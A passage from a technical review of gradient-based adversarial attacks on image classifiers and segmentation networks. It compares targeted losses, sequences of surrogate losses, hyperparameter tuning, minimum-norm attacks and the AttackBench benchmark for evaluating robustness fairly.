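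The singular values are an imperfect test of linearity. Every gradient of a logit such as sin(w·x) lies along w, so the matrix has only one nonzero singular value even though the logit has many peaks. The networks also differ in size, dataset and budget, and an MNIST budget of 0.3 gives the logits far more room to curve than a CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. It would be more direct to run the attack many times on the same target and count how often the runs end at different logit differences.

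### Targeted runs in current evaluations

Most testers now use targeted losses through AutoAttack. In August 2020, Croce and Hein replaced two of its untargeted attacks with targeted ones, partly to handle datasets with many classes. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, applies AutoAttack to 1,024 validation examples for each network.

Adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack lowers measured robust accuracy very little. For one CIFAR-10 network, RobustBench lists 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% under AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted, a difference of two images in 10,000.

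Targeted runs can still find errors that a strong untargeted attack misses. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie and colleagues combined their two-stage attack, an untargeted substitute for AutoAttack that needs much less computation, with each of 16 other attacks in turn. On all ten CIFAR-10 networks, the most effective addition was a version of APGD that targeted nine classes. It lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.05 to 0.52 points. Its nine runs used nine times as many iterations as a single untargeted APGD run, which probably helped.

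The form of the targeted loss matters in short runs. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared the plain logit difference with AutoAttack's targeted ratio loss, using 20 steps of fixed size. The plain difference fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 5,219 of 10,000 images and the ratio on 5,078. The ratio found only two errors that the plain difference missed. In Xie and colleagues' 100-step runs with an adaptive step size, the two forms gave results within 0.05 points of each other when combined with the two-stage attack.

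Whether targets use computation better than restarts seems to depend on the norm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used an algorithm to divide a limited number of queries among different attacks. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. The attacks look for the smallest change that fools the network, so their results give robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. At each stage, the algorithm added the run with the largest average improvement per query across 17 networks. The table shows how it divided 12,000 queries per image.

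| Norm | First untargeted runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |
| L2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| L1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| L0 (number of changed values) | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |

The L-infinity result seems to conflict with Gowal and colleagues' finding that targets were more useful than restarts on CIFAR-10 under the same norm. But the algorithm counted improvements at all perturbation sizes, not just at 8/255. It also could not give a lower-ranked target more computation than a higher-ranked one, so it had to attack the leading classes before trying a less obvious one.

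The attacks that the algorithm chose were also slightly weaker than AutoAttack at the standard L-infinity budgets. On 13 networks that the algorithm had not seen, they left robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average than AutoAttack did. This may be because nine of AutoAttack's ten APGD runs are targeted, but AutoAttack also includes a black-box attack that the algorithm could not choose, which could also explain the difference.

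### The cost of many classes

With 100 iterations per run, targeting each wrong class once takes 900 iterations per image on CIFAR-10, 9,900 on CIFAR-100 and 99,900 on ImageNet. AutoAttack keeps its targeted APGD at 900 iterations per image by using nine targets on every dataset. The attack library Torchattacks instead sets the number of targets to the number of classes minus one, so a tester who enters 1,000 classes for ImageNet gets 999 runs.

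The number of queries also depends on how robust the network is, because an attack can stop attacking an image once it succeeds. Under the L-infinity norm, Scionis and colleagues found that AutoAttack used 192 queries on a network that it reduced to 0% accuracy, and 6,691 on one that stayed 67.8% accurate.

Gao and colleagues tested how much weaker an attack becomes when it tries fewer target classes. Their minimum-margin attack maximises the plain logit difference using APGD's step-size rule. It targets the wrong classes one at a time, from most to least probable, and stops at the first success. The table compares attacks on the top three and top five classes with attacks on all wrong classes.

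| Dataset | Successes kept, top 3 | Time, top 3 | Successes kept, top 5 | Time, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.13% | 33.58% | 99.78% | 55.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.49% | 3.11% | 99.82% | 5.07% |
| SVHN | 98.78% | 33.33% | 99.67% | 55.49% |

On CIFAR-100, three targets out of 99 were enough to find almost every error. The few missed errors still matter when testers compare networks whose robust accuracies differ by a few tenths of a point. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the attack left 46.69% accuracy with three targets and 46.21% with nine. Increasing the nine-target attack from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy only to 46.12%, so adding the six targets reduced accuracy about five times as much as adding the 80 steps.

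The nine-target, 100-step attack matched AutoAttack on this network in 1,421 seconds, about a quarter of AutoAttack's 5,970. The three-target attack took 126 seconds. Gao and colleagues trained this network by standard adversarial training, so the result doesn't show that targeted runs could replace AutoAttack's other components on networks with masked gradients.

The most probable wrong class is not always the easiest to reach. In the linear case, the size of a wrong class's gradient matters as well as its starting logit. At a budget of 8/255, a class that starts 1 logit below the correct class and has a gradient with an L1 norm of 20 gains only 0.63, so it stays below. A class that starts 2 below but has a norm of 80 gains 2.51 and overtakes the correct class. An attacker who ranks classes by their original logits would try the first class before the second, and might never try the second.

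Gao and colleagues' results suggest a way to choose better targets with little extra computation. They first ran a 20-step PGD attack, ranked the wrong classes by their probabilities on the attacked image, and targeted the top three. Compared with ranking by the original image, this lowered robust accuracy from 48.23% to 47.92% on CIFAR-10, from 23.92% to 23.57% on CIFAR-100 and from 52.45% to 51.97% on SVHN. Attacking nine targets lowered it to 47.81%, 23.51% and 51.84%. The additional PGD run therefore recovered about three-quarters or more of what the attack had lost by trying three targets instead of nine. Gao and colleagues nevertheless considered the improvement too limited to justify the extra computation and recommended ranking by the original image.

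## Changing the loss during an attack

Targeting each wrong class separately widens the search but multiplies the computation. Switching to another surrogate loss partway through a single run also widens the search, but it adds no iterations because the attack continues from the point it has already reached.

### Why a sequence can beat each loss alone

Suppose an attacker may change an input by (a, b), with a Euclidean length of at most 0.8, and the logits of three wrong classes differ from the correct logit by

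A: −0.9 − 0.4b

B: −1 + b + a

C: −1 + b − a.

At the original input, A is the leading rival, so the margin-loss attack raises A and moves straight to (0, −0.8), where A is still 0.58 behind. Cross-entropy gives weight to all three rivals. B and C both gain when b rises, and together they outweigh A, so the cross-entropy attack moves to (0, 0.8), where B and C are each 0.2 behind and the network is still correct.

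If the attacker now switches to the margin loss, the attack concentrates on one of the two tied rivals, say B. It moves along the edge of the budget to (0.566, 0.566), where B leads by 0.13. Starting with the margin loss and then switching to cross-entropy fails, because cross-entropy moves the attack from (0, −0.8) back to (0, 0.8).

Running two complete attacks, one with each loss, would also fail here, because keeping the better result for each image only helps if at least one attack has succeeded. Switching losses within one attack can find errors that neither loss finds by itself, but each loss gets only part of the iterations.

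Antoniou and colleagues illustrate the idea with another linear classifier, but with the weights they give, no adversarial example exists within the budget, because the closest competing class always scores at least 0.12 below the correct one.

### Cross-entropy followed by the margin

Their method, alternating objectives, divides a run into stages of equal length, each with its own loss. With two losses and 100 iterations, each loss is used for 50. They tested it on 25 robust networks, using sign updates with a fixed step of ε/4 and no restarts, and started each attack from the original image.

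Cross-entropy followed by the margin loss gave a stronger attack than any single loss on all 25 networks. Compared with the best single loss for each network, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, about 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet.

They also compared the sequence with other ways of combining the two losses. The table gives averages over their 15 CIFAR-10 networks, and every attack in it uses 100 iterations in total.

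| Attack | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 58.47% |
| Margin only | 56.95% |
| Weighted sum of the two, better of two weightings | 56.87% |
| Margin, then cross-entropy | 56.20% |
| Two separate 50-step runs, best result kept | 56.08% |
| Cross-entropy, then margin | 55.80% |

Two separate runs achieve about three-quarters of the improvement over the margin loss. Continuing from the point that cross-entropy reached adds another 0.28 points on average, with gains of 0.11 to 0.46 points on each of the 15 networks. A weighted sum hardly helps, probably because it follows a compromise between the two directions throughout.

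Switching between the margin and DLR losses barely helped, since their gradients usually point in similar directions. Adding DLR as a third stage after cross-entropy and the margin loss changed the results by less than 0.1 points. This three-stage attack used a plain optimizer and a fixed step size, but it still left accuracy 0.42 points lower on average than the best of AutoAttack's three gradient-based components, each run once without targets.

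### When half of the margin loss misleads

An earlier method, margin decomposition, starts with only part of a loss. An attack can raise the margin by raising the leading rival's logit or by lowering the correct class's. Ma and colleagues found that these two can conflict. If raising a pixel changes the rival's logit at a rate of −1 and the correct logit at a rate of −3, the margin rises at a rate of 2, so the attack raises the pixel. As the pixel keeps rising, the correct logit may stop falling while the rival's continues to fall. The attack would then have done better to follow the gradient of the rival's logit alone and lower the pixel.

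Ma and colleagues call this situation imbalanced gradients. To measure the imbalance, they take only the pixels where the two parts of the gradient have opposite signs and group them by which part is larger in magnitude. They add up the absolute margin gradients in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. For example, if the total is 2 where the rival class's part is larger and 6 where the correct class's part is larger, the ratio is 3.

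Four CIFAR-10 defences had much higher imbalance ratios than a network with standard adversarial training. Against those four, 20-step PGD that only raised the rival class's logit was stronger than PGD on the full margin, but it was weaker against the network with standard adversarial training. For one defence, the margin was flat in the direction that lowered the correct logit and rose sharply in the opposite direction, so an attack could succeed by first making the network more confident. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, as a major cause of the imbalance.

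Their attack has two stages:

1. Raise the rival's logit in even-numbered runs, and lower the correct class's logit in odd-numbered runs.
2. Switch to the full margin loss for the remaining iterations.

On six of 17 defences, this lowered robust accuracy by more than 2% compared with the best single attack they tried.

Antoniou and colleagues doubt that imbalance explains the improvement. Their three-stage attack uses only losses that combine several logits, so imbalance could affect all of them, yet it beat margin decomposition on 13 of 15 networks with the same step-size schedule. They suggest that the improvement may come from switching losses. But their 15 networks include none of the four highly imbalanced defences, so the comparison does not rule out that splitting the margin helps on such networks.

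### How long the opening loss needs to run

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* applies margin decomposition to probabilities in its two-stage probability margin attack (PMA). The first 25 of PMA's 100 iterations use one term of the probability margin, and the other 75 use the whole margin. Xie and colleagues use a single run, and by their formula it starts by lowering the correct class's probability, p(y). The gradient of −p(y) is p(y) times the gradient of cross-entropy, so the two gradients have the same signs. With sign updates, PMA therefore amounts to 25 steps on cross-entropy followed by 75 on the probability margin.

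PMA lowered accuracy on all 29 networks by 0.52 to 1.06 points more than PGD on the probability margin alone. It also beat alternating objectives on every network, by a median of 0.15 points. On an ImageNet network, it took 718 seconds, compared with 742 seconds for PGD with the same loss.

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) uses cross-entropy only to initialise APGD. It computes one cross-entropy gradient, averaged over repeated passes if the network is random, and then runs 100 iterations on DLR. In standard APGD, the initial gradient directs the large first step, so cross-entropy in effect determines the corner of the allowed set from which DLR continues.

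A further variant adds a few steps before the main DLR loop. Each step picks the class with the tenth-highest logit, which on CIFAR-10 is the lowest, and pushes the image away from that class. These steps end when the chosen class stops changing. The table shows the results on a CIFAR-10 WRN-28-10 that classifies 92.44% of unmodified images correctly.

| APGD variant | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
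| Cross-entropy throughout | 70.28% | 272 s |
| DLR start, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 s |
| DLR throughout | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy start, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy start, added steps, then DLR | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

The added steps bring the untargeted attack within 0.15 points of the targeted one in a seventh of the time. Across all 12 settings tested, starting with cross-entropy improved on DLR alone by 0.18 to 1.10 points, and the extra steps improved on that by up to 0.41 points. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried the reverse order in eight settings, and it was always weaker than DLR alone but stronger than cross-entropy alone.

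On the same network, Xie and colleagues report 67.46% for alternating objectives, 67.42% for margin decomposition and 67.33% for PMA. Their figures for ordinary APGD are within 0.1 points of those in the table, so the two sets of results are roughly comparable. A longer opening stage therefore seems to add at most a few tenths of a point to what one gradient achieves.

### Five losses in repeated cycles

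Sequential Difference Maximization (*SDM*; Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) switches losses much more often. It divides an attack into cycles, each cycle into five stages, and each stage into a few steps. With 100 iterations, it runs two cycles with ten steps per stage.

SDM's first stage lowers the correct class's probability. Each later stage uses the probability margin divided by a term that depends on one other class. While the network is still correct, this pushes down the second-, third-, fourth- or fifth-largest probability so that the leading rival can gain. In the second stage, however, the second-largest probability is the leading rival's own, so the divisor is a tiny constant and the gradient has the same signs as that of the ordinary probability margin. SDM's first two stages therefore follow the same pair of losses as PMA, and SDM adds the later stages.

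Liu and colleagues also measured how often cross-entropy is highest at an input the network still classifies correctly, a failure that Robey and colleagues had described in theory. On 190 CIFAR-10 images, PGD on cross-entropy failed to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-18, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded. PGD's failed examples for these images had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average than the successful ones. SDM fooled the network on 170 of the 190.

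In the main comparison, each attack ran for 500 iterations on 24 combinations of network, training method and dataset. SDM's success rate was 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points higher than the best rate among PGD, APGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. SDM beat APGD by about four points on average, but APGD was a weak baseline on several of these networks, where Carlini and Wagner's attack did much better.

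SDM's average success rate was 0.25 points below AutoAttack's, while using 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the average success rate by 0.41 points. Liu and colleagues did not compare SDM with PMA or alternating objectives, so it remains unclear how much the extra stages help.

### Eight losses at once

Instead of switching losses at fixed times, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, optimise eight losses together. With a single adversarial image, the attack maximises

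g = −μ log( e^(−f₁/μ) + … + e^(−f₈/μ) ),

where f₁ to f₈ are the losses and μ controls the smoothing. This is a smooth version of the smallest loss. The gradient of g is a weighted average of the eight gradients, with the largest weight on the loss that is furthest behind. For three losses with values 0, 1 and 2 and μ = 1, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. As the lagging loss catches up, its weight falls, so the attack changes its emphasis without a schedule.

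The attack can also optimise several images together. Each loss is then computed mainly from the image on which it is highest, so different images can be optimised for different losses. The updates follow APGD's rules for momentum and step size.

Guo and colleagues tested MOS-Attack on 17 networks. With one image and 50 iterations, its success rate was 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points higher than that of one APGD run on cross-entropy. On every network, it also beat five 100-step runs of the conjugate-gradient attack ACG with the margin loss, by 0.1 to 2.1 points. With five images, it came within 0.2 points of eight separate APGD runs, one with each loss, and beat them on ten of the 17 networks.

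These improvements come more from the choice of losses than from optimising them together. Four of the eight losses came from automatic searches for loss functions, and the best of the eight separate APGD runs always used one of these four. On four networks, Guo and colleagues also tested the attack with only three losses. With cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses, it was 0.20 to 0.26 points weaker than APGD on cross-entropy alone. With three of the searched losses, it was 2.0 to 2.8 points stronger than with those three.

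The formula also makes the result depend on the scale of each loss. One of the searched losses never falls below e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Unless the code rescales this loss or μ is very large, it has practically no weight.

### A gradual change in image segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so an attacker has to change thousands of predictions with one perturbation. The usual surrogate is the average cross-entropy over all pixels. Its gradient is largest at pixels where the correct class already has a low probability. Much of each update therefore goes toward raising the loss at pixels that the network already misclassifies.

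Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, replace cross-entropy at each pixel with a family of losses,

L(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q),

where p is the probability of the correct class. As q approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^(1−q). With q = −2, the multiplier is 0.73 for a pixel with p = 0.9 and one in a million for a pixel with p = 0.01. With q = 1, it is 1 for both.

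TsallisPGD raises q steadily from −2 to 1 over 300 APGD iterations, so it concentrates on confidently correct pixels at the start and ends with ordinary cross-entropy. A whole-image classifier makes only one prediction, so p^(1−q) would multiply the entire gradient by one positive number and leave its signs unchanged. The schedule shifts effort between pixels, unlike the earlier sequences, which shift it between wrong classes.

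No fixed q was best everywhere. On a robust network for the Pascal VOC dataset at a budget of 12/255, pixel accuracy was 52.4% with q = 1 and 31.5% with q = −1. The gradual schedule lowered it to 30.7%. Running several complete attacks, each with a different fixed q, and keeping the best result lowered it further to 27.2%, but took several times as much computation.

In all nine settings that allow this comparison, the schedule did at least as well as the best fixed q, and at most 0.8 points better. That advantage may be noise, because two sets of runs with ordinary cross-entropy differ by up to 1.6 points in the same settings. The schedule's main benefit is that testers needn't search for q. TsallisPGD achieved the lowest pixel accuracy, or tied for it, in 16 of 21 settings when compared with five other segmentation attacks.

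### Order, starting point or tuning

Tuning probably explains little of the improvement in longer classification attacks. Xie and colleagues chose 25 opening iterations after comparing five lengths on six networks that also appear in their main results, which could make PMA look better than it is. But varying the length from 15 to 35 changed robust accuracy by at most 0.07 points, apart from one entry that looks like a copying error. Liu and colleagues also tuned SDM on networks from their comparison. With ten iterations, using five stages instead of two raised SDM's average success rate by 3.4 points, but with 50 iterations the rate varied by less than 0.1 points across the allocations they tried.

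The step-size schedule has a modest, separate effect. When Antoniou and colleagues replaced the fixed step in their three-stage attack with Ma and colleagues' cosine decay, robust accuracy fell by a further 0.15 points on average. Their main comparison used the same fixed step for single losses and for sequences of losses, so step size cannot explain the gains in that comparison.

The effect of loss order is harder to separate from that of the starting point, because the first loss affects the result only through the point where the second loss starts. Antoniou and colleagues found that attacks starting with the margin loss were 0.40 points weaker on average than those starting with cross-entropy. They were even slightly weaker than two separate runs, so the end point of another loss is not always a good starting point. One explanation is that cross-entropy raises the scores of several rival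 classes early, and the margin loss then selects among them. This would also fit the strength of the probability margin and MIFPE, which similarly narrow the set of rival classes within a single loss.

The steps added by Al-Najjar and Jelasity fit that explanation less well. Their formula pushes the image away from an unlikely class in a way that also favours the correct class's logit. If these steps still strengthen the attack, part of the benefit may come simply from moving the image to a different region.

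APGD's record of the best point could also affect Al-Najjar and Jelasity's results. Cross-entropy is never negative, while DLR is negative for every correctly classified image. If the code carries the initial cross-entropy value into the DLR phase, no later image that the network still classifies correctly can count as an improvement. Each halving of the step size would then send the attack back to its starting point. Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't say whether they reset the value.

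A direct test would run the same margin or DLR attack from three kinds of starting point: the end of a short cross-entropy run, the end of an equally short run on a random combination of logits, and a random corner of the allowed set. All three should use the same total number of gradient computations, and the record of the best loss should be reset when the loss changes. If the cross-entropy start gave clearly better results, the direction of the opening loss would matter, but if all three did equally well, a varied set of starting points would be enough.

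## Tuning the choices together and comparing attacks fairly

The best loss, optimizer and step size for a network depend on one another, so a tester who tunes them one at a time can miss a strong combination. The best settings also depend on how many iterations and restarts the tester can run.

### How the choices interact

Rescaling the surrogate loss changes raw-gradient updates but not sign updates, and it affects Adam only when gradients approach η, the constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a tester multiplies the loss by one millionth, so that a pixel's gradient falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹. A raw-gradient attack then needs a step size a million times as large. With the default η, Adam's first step falls from 99.999% of a full step to 9%. This can make Adam look weak, although lowering η would fix the problem.

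The sign rule removes the effect of the loss's scale, but the scale of the logits can still weaken cross-entropy. If cross-entropy fails with every optimizer, the tester should rescale the logits or try a margin loss before searching for a better step size.

Step sizes don't carry over between optimizers. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, tuned an attack on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, scaling each gradient to a Euclidean length of 1 before passing it to the optimizer. On one network, they chose an initial step size of 1.222 for ordinary gradient descent and 4.073 for Adam, with different schedules. The step sizes differ by a factor of about three, but the resulting pixel changes differ far more. Across 3,072 pixel values, a gradient of length 1 has a typical value of 0.018, so gradient descent first moves a typical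 pixel by about 5.6 brightness levels out of 255. Adam rescales each pixel's gradient to about 1, so without the projection, its first step would move every pixel by about four times the brightness range.

The best step size also depends on the number of iterations. A sign attack needs an average step of at least ε/10 to cross a pixel's whole allowed range of 2ε in 20 iterations, but only ε/100 to cross it in 200. A step size tuned on short runs may therefore be larger than necessary for long ones.

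### What tuning gains

Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD on two networks with public leaderboards, both trained by Mądry and colleagues. The third column of the table shows results with the same numbers of steps and restarts as the leaderboard attack, which was 50 runs of 100 steps on MNIST and 10 runs of 20 steps on CIFAR-10. The last column shows results with 1,800 runs on MNIST and 180 on CIFAR-10, each of 1,000 steps.

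| Network | Leaderboard PGD | Tuned PGD, same computation | Tuned PGD, far more computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89.62% | 89.03% | 88.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.21% | 45.18% | 44.51% |

With equal computation, tuning the attack produced 59 more errors among the 10,000 MNIST test images but only three more on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard settings were evidently close to the best for an untargeted 20-step attack on the CIFAR-10 network. But targeting each wrong class in turn was a much stronger attack, and lowered accuracy to 44.05%.

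Gowal and colleagues recommend starting with Adam, the margin loss and their usual step-size schedule, which decays from 0.1. They suggest tuning the optimizer, loss and step size with a single run per image, then using the remaining computation for restarts.

This order takes little compute, but it can favour the wrong attack. Suppose attack A fools a network on the same 50 images in every run, while attack B has a 50% chance on each of 80 images. A single run favours A, with 50 errors against an average of 40 for B. After five runs, A has still found only 50 errors, while B has found an average of 77.5. A tester can guard against this by comparing the best two or three settings again with several restarts.

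Tuning matters far more on networks with distorted loss surfaces. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined logit squeezing, a training method that penalises large logits. They searched a grid of step sizes and iteration counts, then added restarts. The table compares logit squeezing with adversarial training on 1,000 test images.

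| Network | Default PGD | Larger steps, more iterations | The same with many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55 levels at a budget of 76.5 levels. The stronger attack took 200 steps of 50 levels, so on this loss surface a longer run worked better with much larger steps. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked more robust than adversarial training under the default settings, but less robust under the stronger attack.

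### More steps or more restarts

With a fixed total number of iterations, extra restarts make each run shorter. Suppose a 100-step run fools the network on a given image 30% of the time. Five independent 20-step runs do better only if each succeeds more than 6.9% of the time, because 1 − (1 − 0.069)⁵ ≈ 30%. When every starting point leads to almost the same final image, the runs aren't independent and restarts add little.

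On six recent robust networks, one long run was a stronger attack than several short runs with the same total number of iterations. The supplement to *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* divides 100 iterations of the two-stage attack PMA among one, two or five runs. Compared with one run, robust accuracy was 0.01 to 0.08 percentage points higher with two runs and 0.23 to 0.46 points higher with five. PMA changes its loss during every run, which may put short runs at a particular disadvantage.

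Gowal and colleagues concluded that the number of restarts mattered much more than the choice of loss on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which is far less linear. Mosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern on a related defence. They used 10,000 restarts on single images and found that some images have adversarial examples that PGD reaches only from rare starting points. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, 50 restarts have a 5% chance of finding an adversarial example, while 10,000 restarts are almost certain to find one.

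A tester can look for the right balance between iterations and restarts by lengthening a single run until robust accuracy levels off, then adding restarts until it levels off again. Stopping work on each image at the first successful attack saves much of the computation. Doldo and colleagues found that successful attacks often need fewer than ten iterations, although a few images take thousands.

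### Automatic search with a minimum-norm attack

PGD looks for an error within a fixed budget, whereas a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, automated the tuning of one such attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN). FMN updates both the image and the budget at every iteration:

1. If the current image fools the network, multiply the budget by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
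2. Take a gradient step on the surrogate loss, as in PGD.
3. Project the result into the new budget.

The factor γ starts at 0.05 and decays towards zero. At the starting value, a budget of 10 levels becomes 9.5 after a success or 10.5 after a failure. These adjustments move the attack closer to the class boundary, and it returns the smallest successful change it has found.

One FMN run estimates robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest changes for five images are 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12 levels, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 4 levels and 40% at a budget of 8. A tester has to repeat PGD at many budgets to get the same curve.

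Mura and colleagues combined three losses (cross-entropy, margin and DLR) with four pairings of optimizer and schedule, for a total of 12 configurations. For each configuration and network, they ran 32 trials with different step sizes, momentum values and other settings. The first eight trials were spread over the search range. A statistical model then predicted the median size of the smallest changes for untried settings and estimated the uncertainty of each prediction. Each later trial used settings whose predictions were promising or uncertain. This method, Bayesian optimization, needs far fewer trials than a full grid.

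The evaluation used 12 robust networks, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, and 1,000 images held out from tuning. The configuration that ranked first in tuning lowered robust accuracy 1.9 to 3.9 points further than the original FMN did.

The comparison with Auto-PGD is closer. Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN beat both the cross-entropy and DLR versions of APGD on all but two of the networks. On CIFAR-10, however, that result uses the best of three FMN configurations on the test images. With only the configuration that ranked first in tuning, FMN beat the better APGD version on seven of the 12 networks, tied on one and lost on four. Taking the best of several attacks is unfair when comparing the strength of attacks, although it is a sound way to measure a network's robustness.

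The chosen settings varied widely but gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, the selected step sizes ranged from 0.031 to 0.30, yet the median change under the third-best configuration was never more than 3% larger than under the best. Five of these 27 step sizes were at the lower limit of the search range, so smaller steps might have worked better.

Gradient descent with DLR and cosine decay was the best configuration on six of the nine CIFAR-10 networks. DLR's success more likely comes from the third logit's effect on the direction of the steps than from the loss's independence from the scale of the logits. Mura and colleagues credit the scale independence, which they say makes the step size easier to tune. But under the L-infinity norm, their attack takes the sign of the gradient before passing it to the optimizer, which already removes the scale of the margin loss.

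Taking the sign of the gradient first also changes how Adam behaves. Apart from a small weight-decay term, its inputs are all +1 or −1, so their squares are all 1. Dividing by the root of the average square therefore does almost nothing, and Adam mostly averages past signs. Adam's results in this attack are weak evidence of how well it works on unsigned gradients.

In the earlier study by Floris and colleagues, the poor results with cross-entropy probably reflect a fault in the set-up more than a weakness of the loss. On small samples, their tuned attacks left an average robust accuracy of 64% to 68% with the margin loss and 83% to 96% with cross-entropy. Adam with a step size that fell when progress stalled was the strongest combination with the margin loss and tied for the weakest with cross-entropy, but this apparent interaction may come from the same fault. Gradient descent with cosine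 decay and cross-entropy left one network 86% accurate in the first study and what appears to be the same network 65.8% accurate in the second, after the researchers had revised the attack.

Tuning takes much longer than running a single attack. An FMN run on 128 images took 7.5 seconds, while tuning one configuration took 263 seconds. At that rate, tuning all 12 configurations takes about 53 minutes per network. In a separate timing test, a tuned FMN run found a median change of 0.053 in about 5 seconds, while APGD took about 15 seconds to reach 0.054 by trying four budgets for each image. Those times exclude tuning, and the difference between 0.053 and 0.054 is smaller than the gap between the budgets APGD tried.

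### AttackBench

Papers that introduce an attack often compare it with older attacks that were given less computation or less tuning. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under the same conditions. It allows 2,000 queries (forward or backward passes) per image. An ordinary PGD iteration uses one forward and one backward pass, so PGD gets 1,000 iterations. Counting queries is fairer than counting iterations because some attacks compute two gradients per iteration or use queries for restarts.

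AttackBench wraps the network in code that counts queries and records the best adversarial example, even if the attack itself would discard it. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, such as PGD, it searches for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image.

The score compares two curves of robust accuracy against the budget. One belongs to the attack, and the other combines the best result of all tested attacks for each image. Let A be the accuracy on unmodified images, ε₀ the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero, S the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and S* the area under the combined curve. Then

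optimality = (A · ε₀ − S) / (A · ε₀ − S*).

If A is 0.9 and ε₀ is 20 levels, A · ε₀ is 18. If the areas are 7.2 for the attack and 6 for the combination, the attack scores (18 − 7.2)/(18 − 6), or 90%. Cinà and colleagues average these scores over several networks to rank the attacks. A score of 100% would mean only that no other tested attack found a smaller change on any image. An attack that is excellent at 8/255 can rank poorly if it does badly at other budgets.

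One study tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks with default settings. It reports 815 experiments in total, although its counts for the two datasets add up to 650. APGD and its targeted version led on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm, with scores of 97.5% and 97.6%, compared with 62.9% for one-step FGSM.

Different implementations of the same attack could score very differently. Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its designers' code and about 26% in the ART library. The ART version defaults to five random starts instead of one, so it used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. In a test at a single budget with no query limit, the extra starts would normally make the attack stronger.

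On ImageNet under the L-infinity norm, APGD scored 97.0% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% with the original code. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses DLR by default, while the original code uses cross-entropy. The loss alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because the original code was among the best on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. AdvLib was also the only library that could give each image its own budget, which may have made the search for the smallest budget more efficient.

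Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalised their gradients or took their sign, and most changed the step size during the run. No first-place attack used a fixed step size, and only a few of the leading attacks used Adam or momentum. These patterns agree with many of the controlled experiments on PGD, but they don't isolate the effect of any one choice, since the attacks differ in several ways.

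### Combining minimum-norm attacks

AttackBench scores each attack separately, but a weaker attack may succeed on images that a stronger one misses. Scionis and colleagues therefore used their algorithm for dividing queries to build combinations of minimum-norm attacks that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger combination contains the smaller one, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same runs later. The table compares the largest combination with AutoAttack at the standard budgets, on 13 networks that the researchers hadn't used to design the combinations.

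| Norm | Networks where the combination matched or beat AutoAttack | Average robust accuracy, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |

AutoAttack used at most about 7,000 queries per image on these networks, so the comparison at 12,000 queries favours the combinations. With only 4,000 queries, though, the L2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks. The combinations contain only white-box gradient attacks, so they are a poor choice for networks with masked gradients.

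Unlike AutoAttack, the combinations give a full curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget, which matters because the ranking of networks changes with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. When they varied the L-infinity budget on ImageNet, all ten networks moved at least two places.

They also suggest a way to save computation when comparing a new network with an established one. If 4,000 queries already lower the new network's whole curve below the established network's 12,000-query curve, further queries can only widen the gap. This holds only for that combination of attacks, because a different attack could still find errors in the established network and reverse the order.

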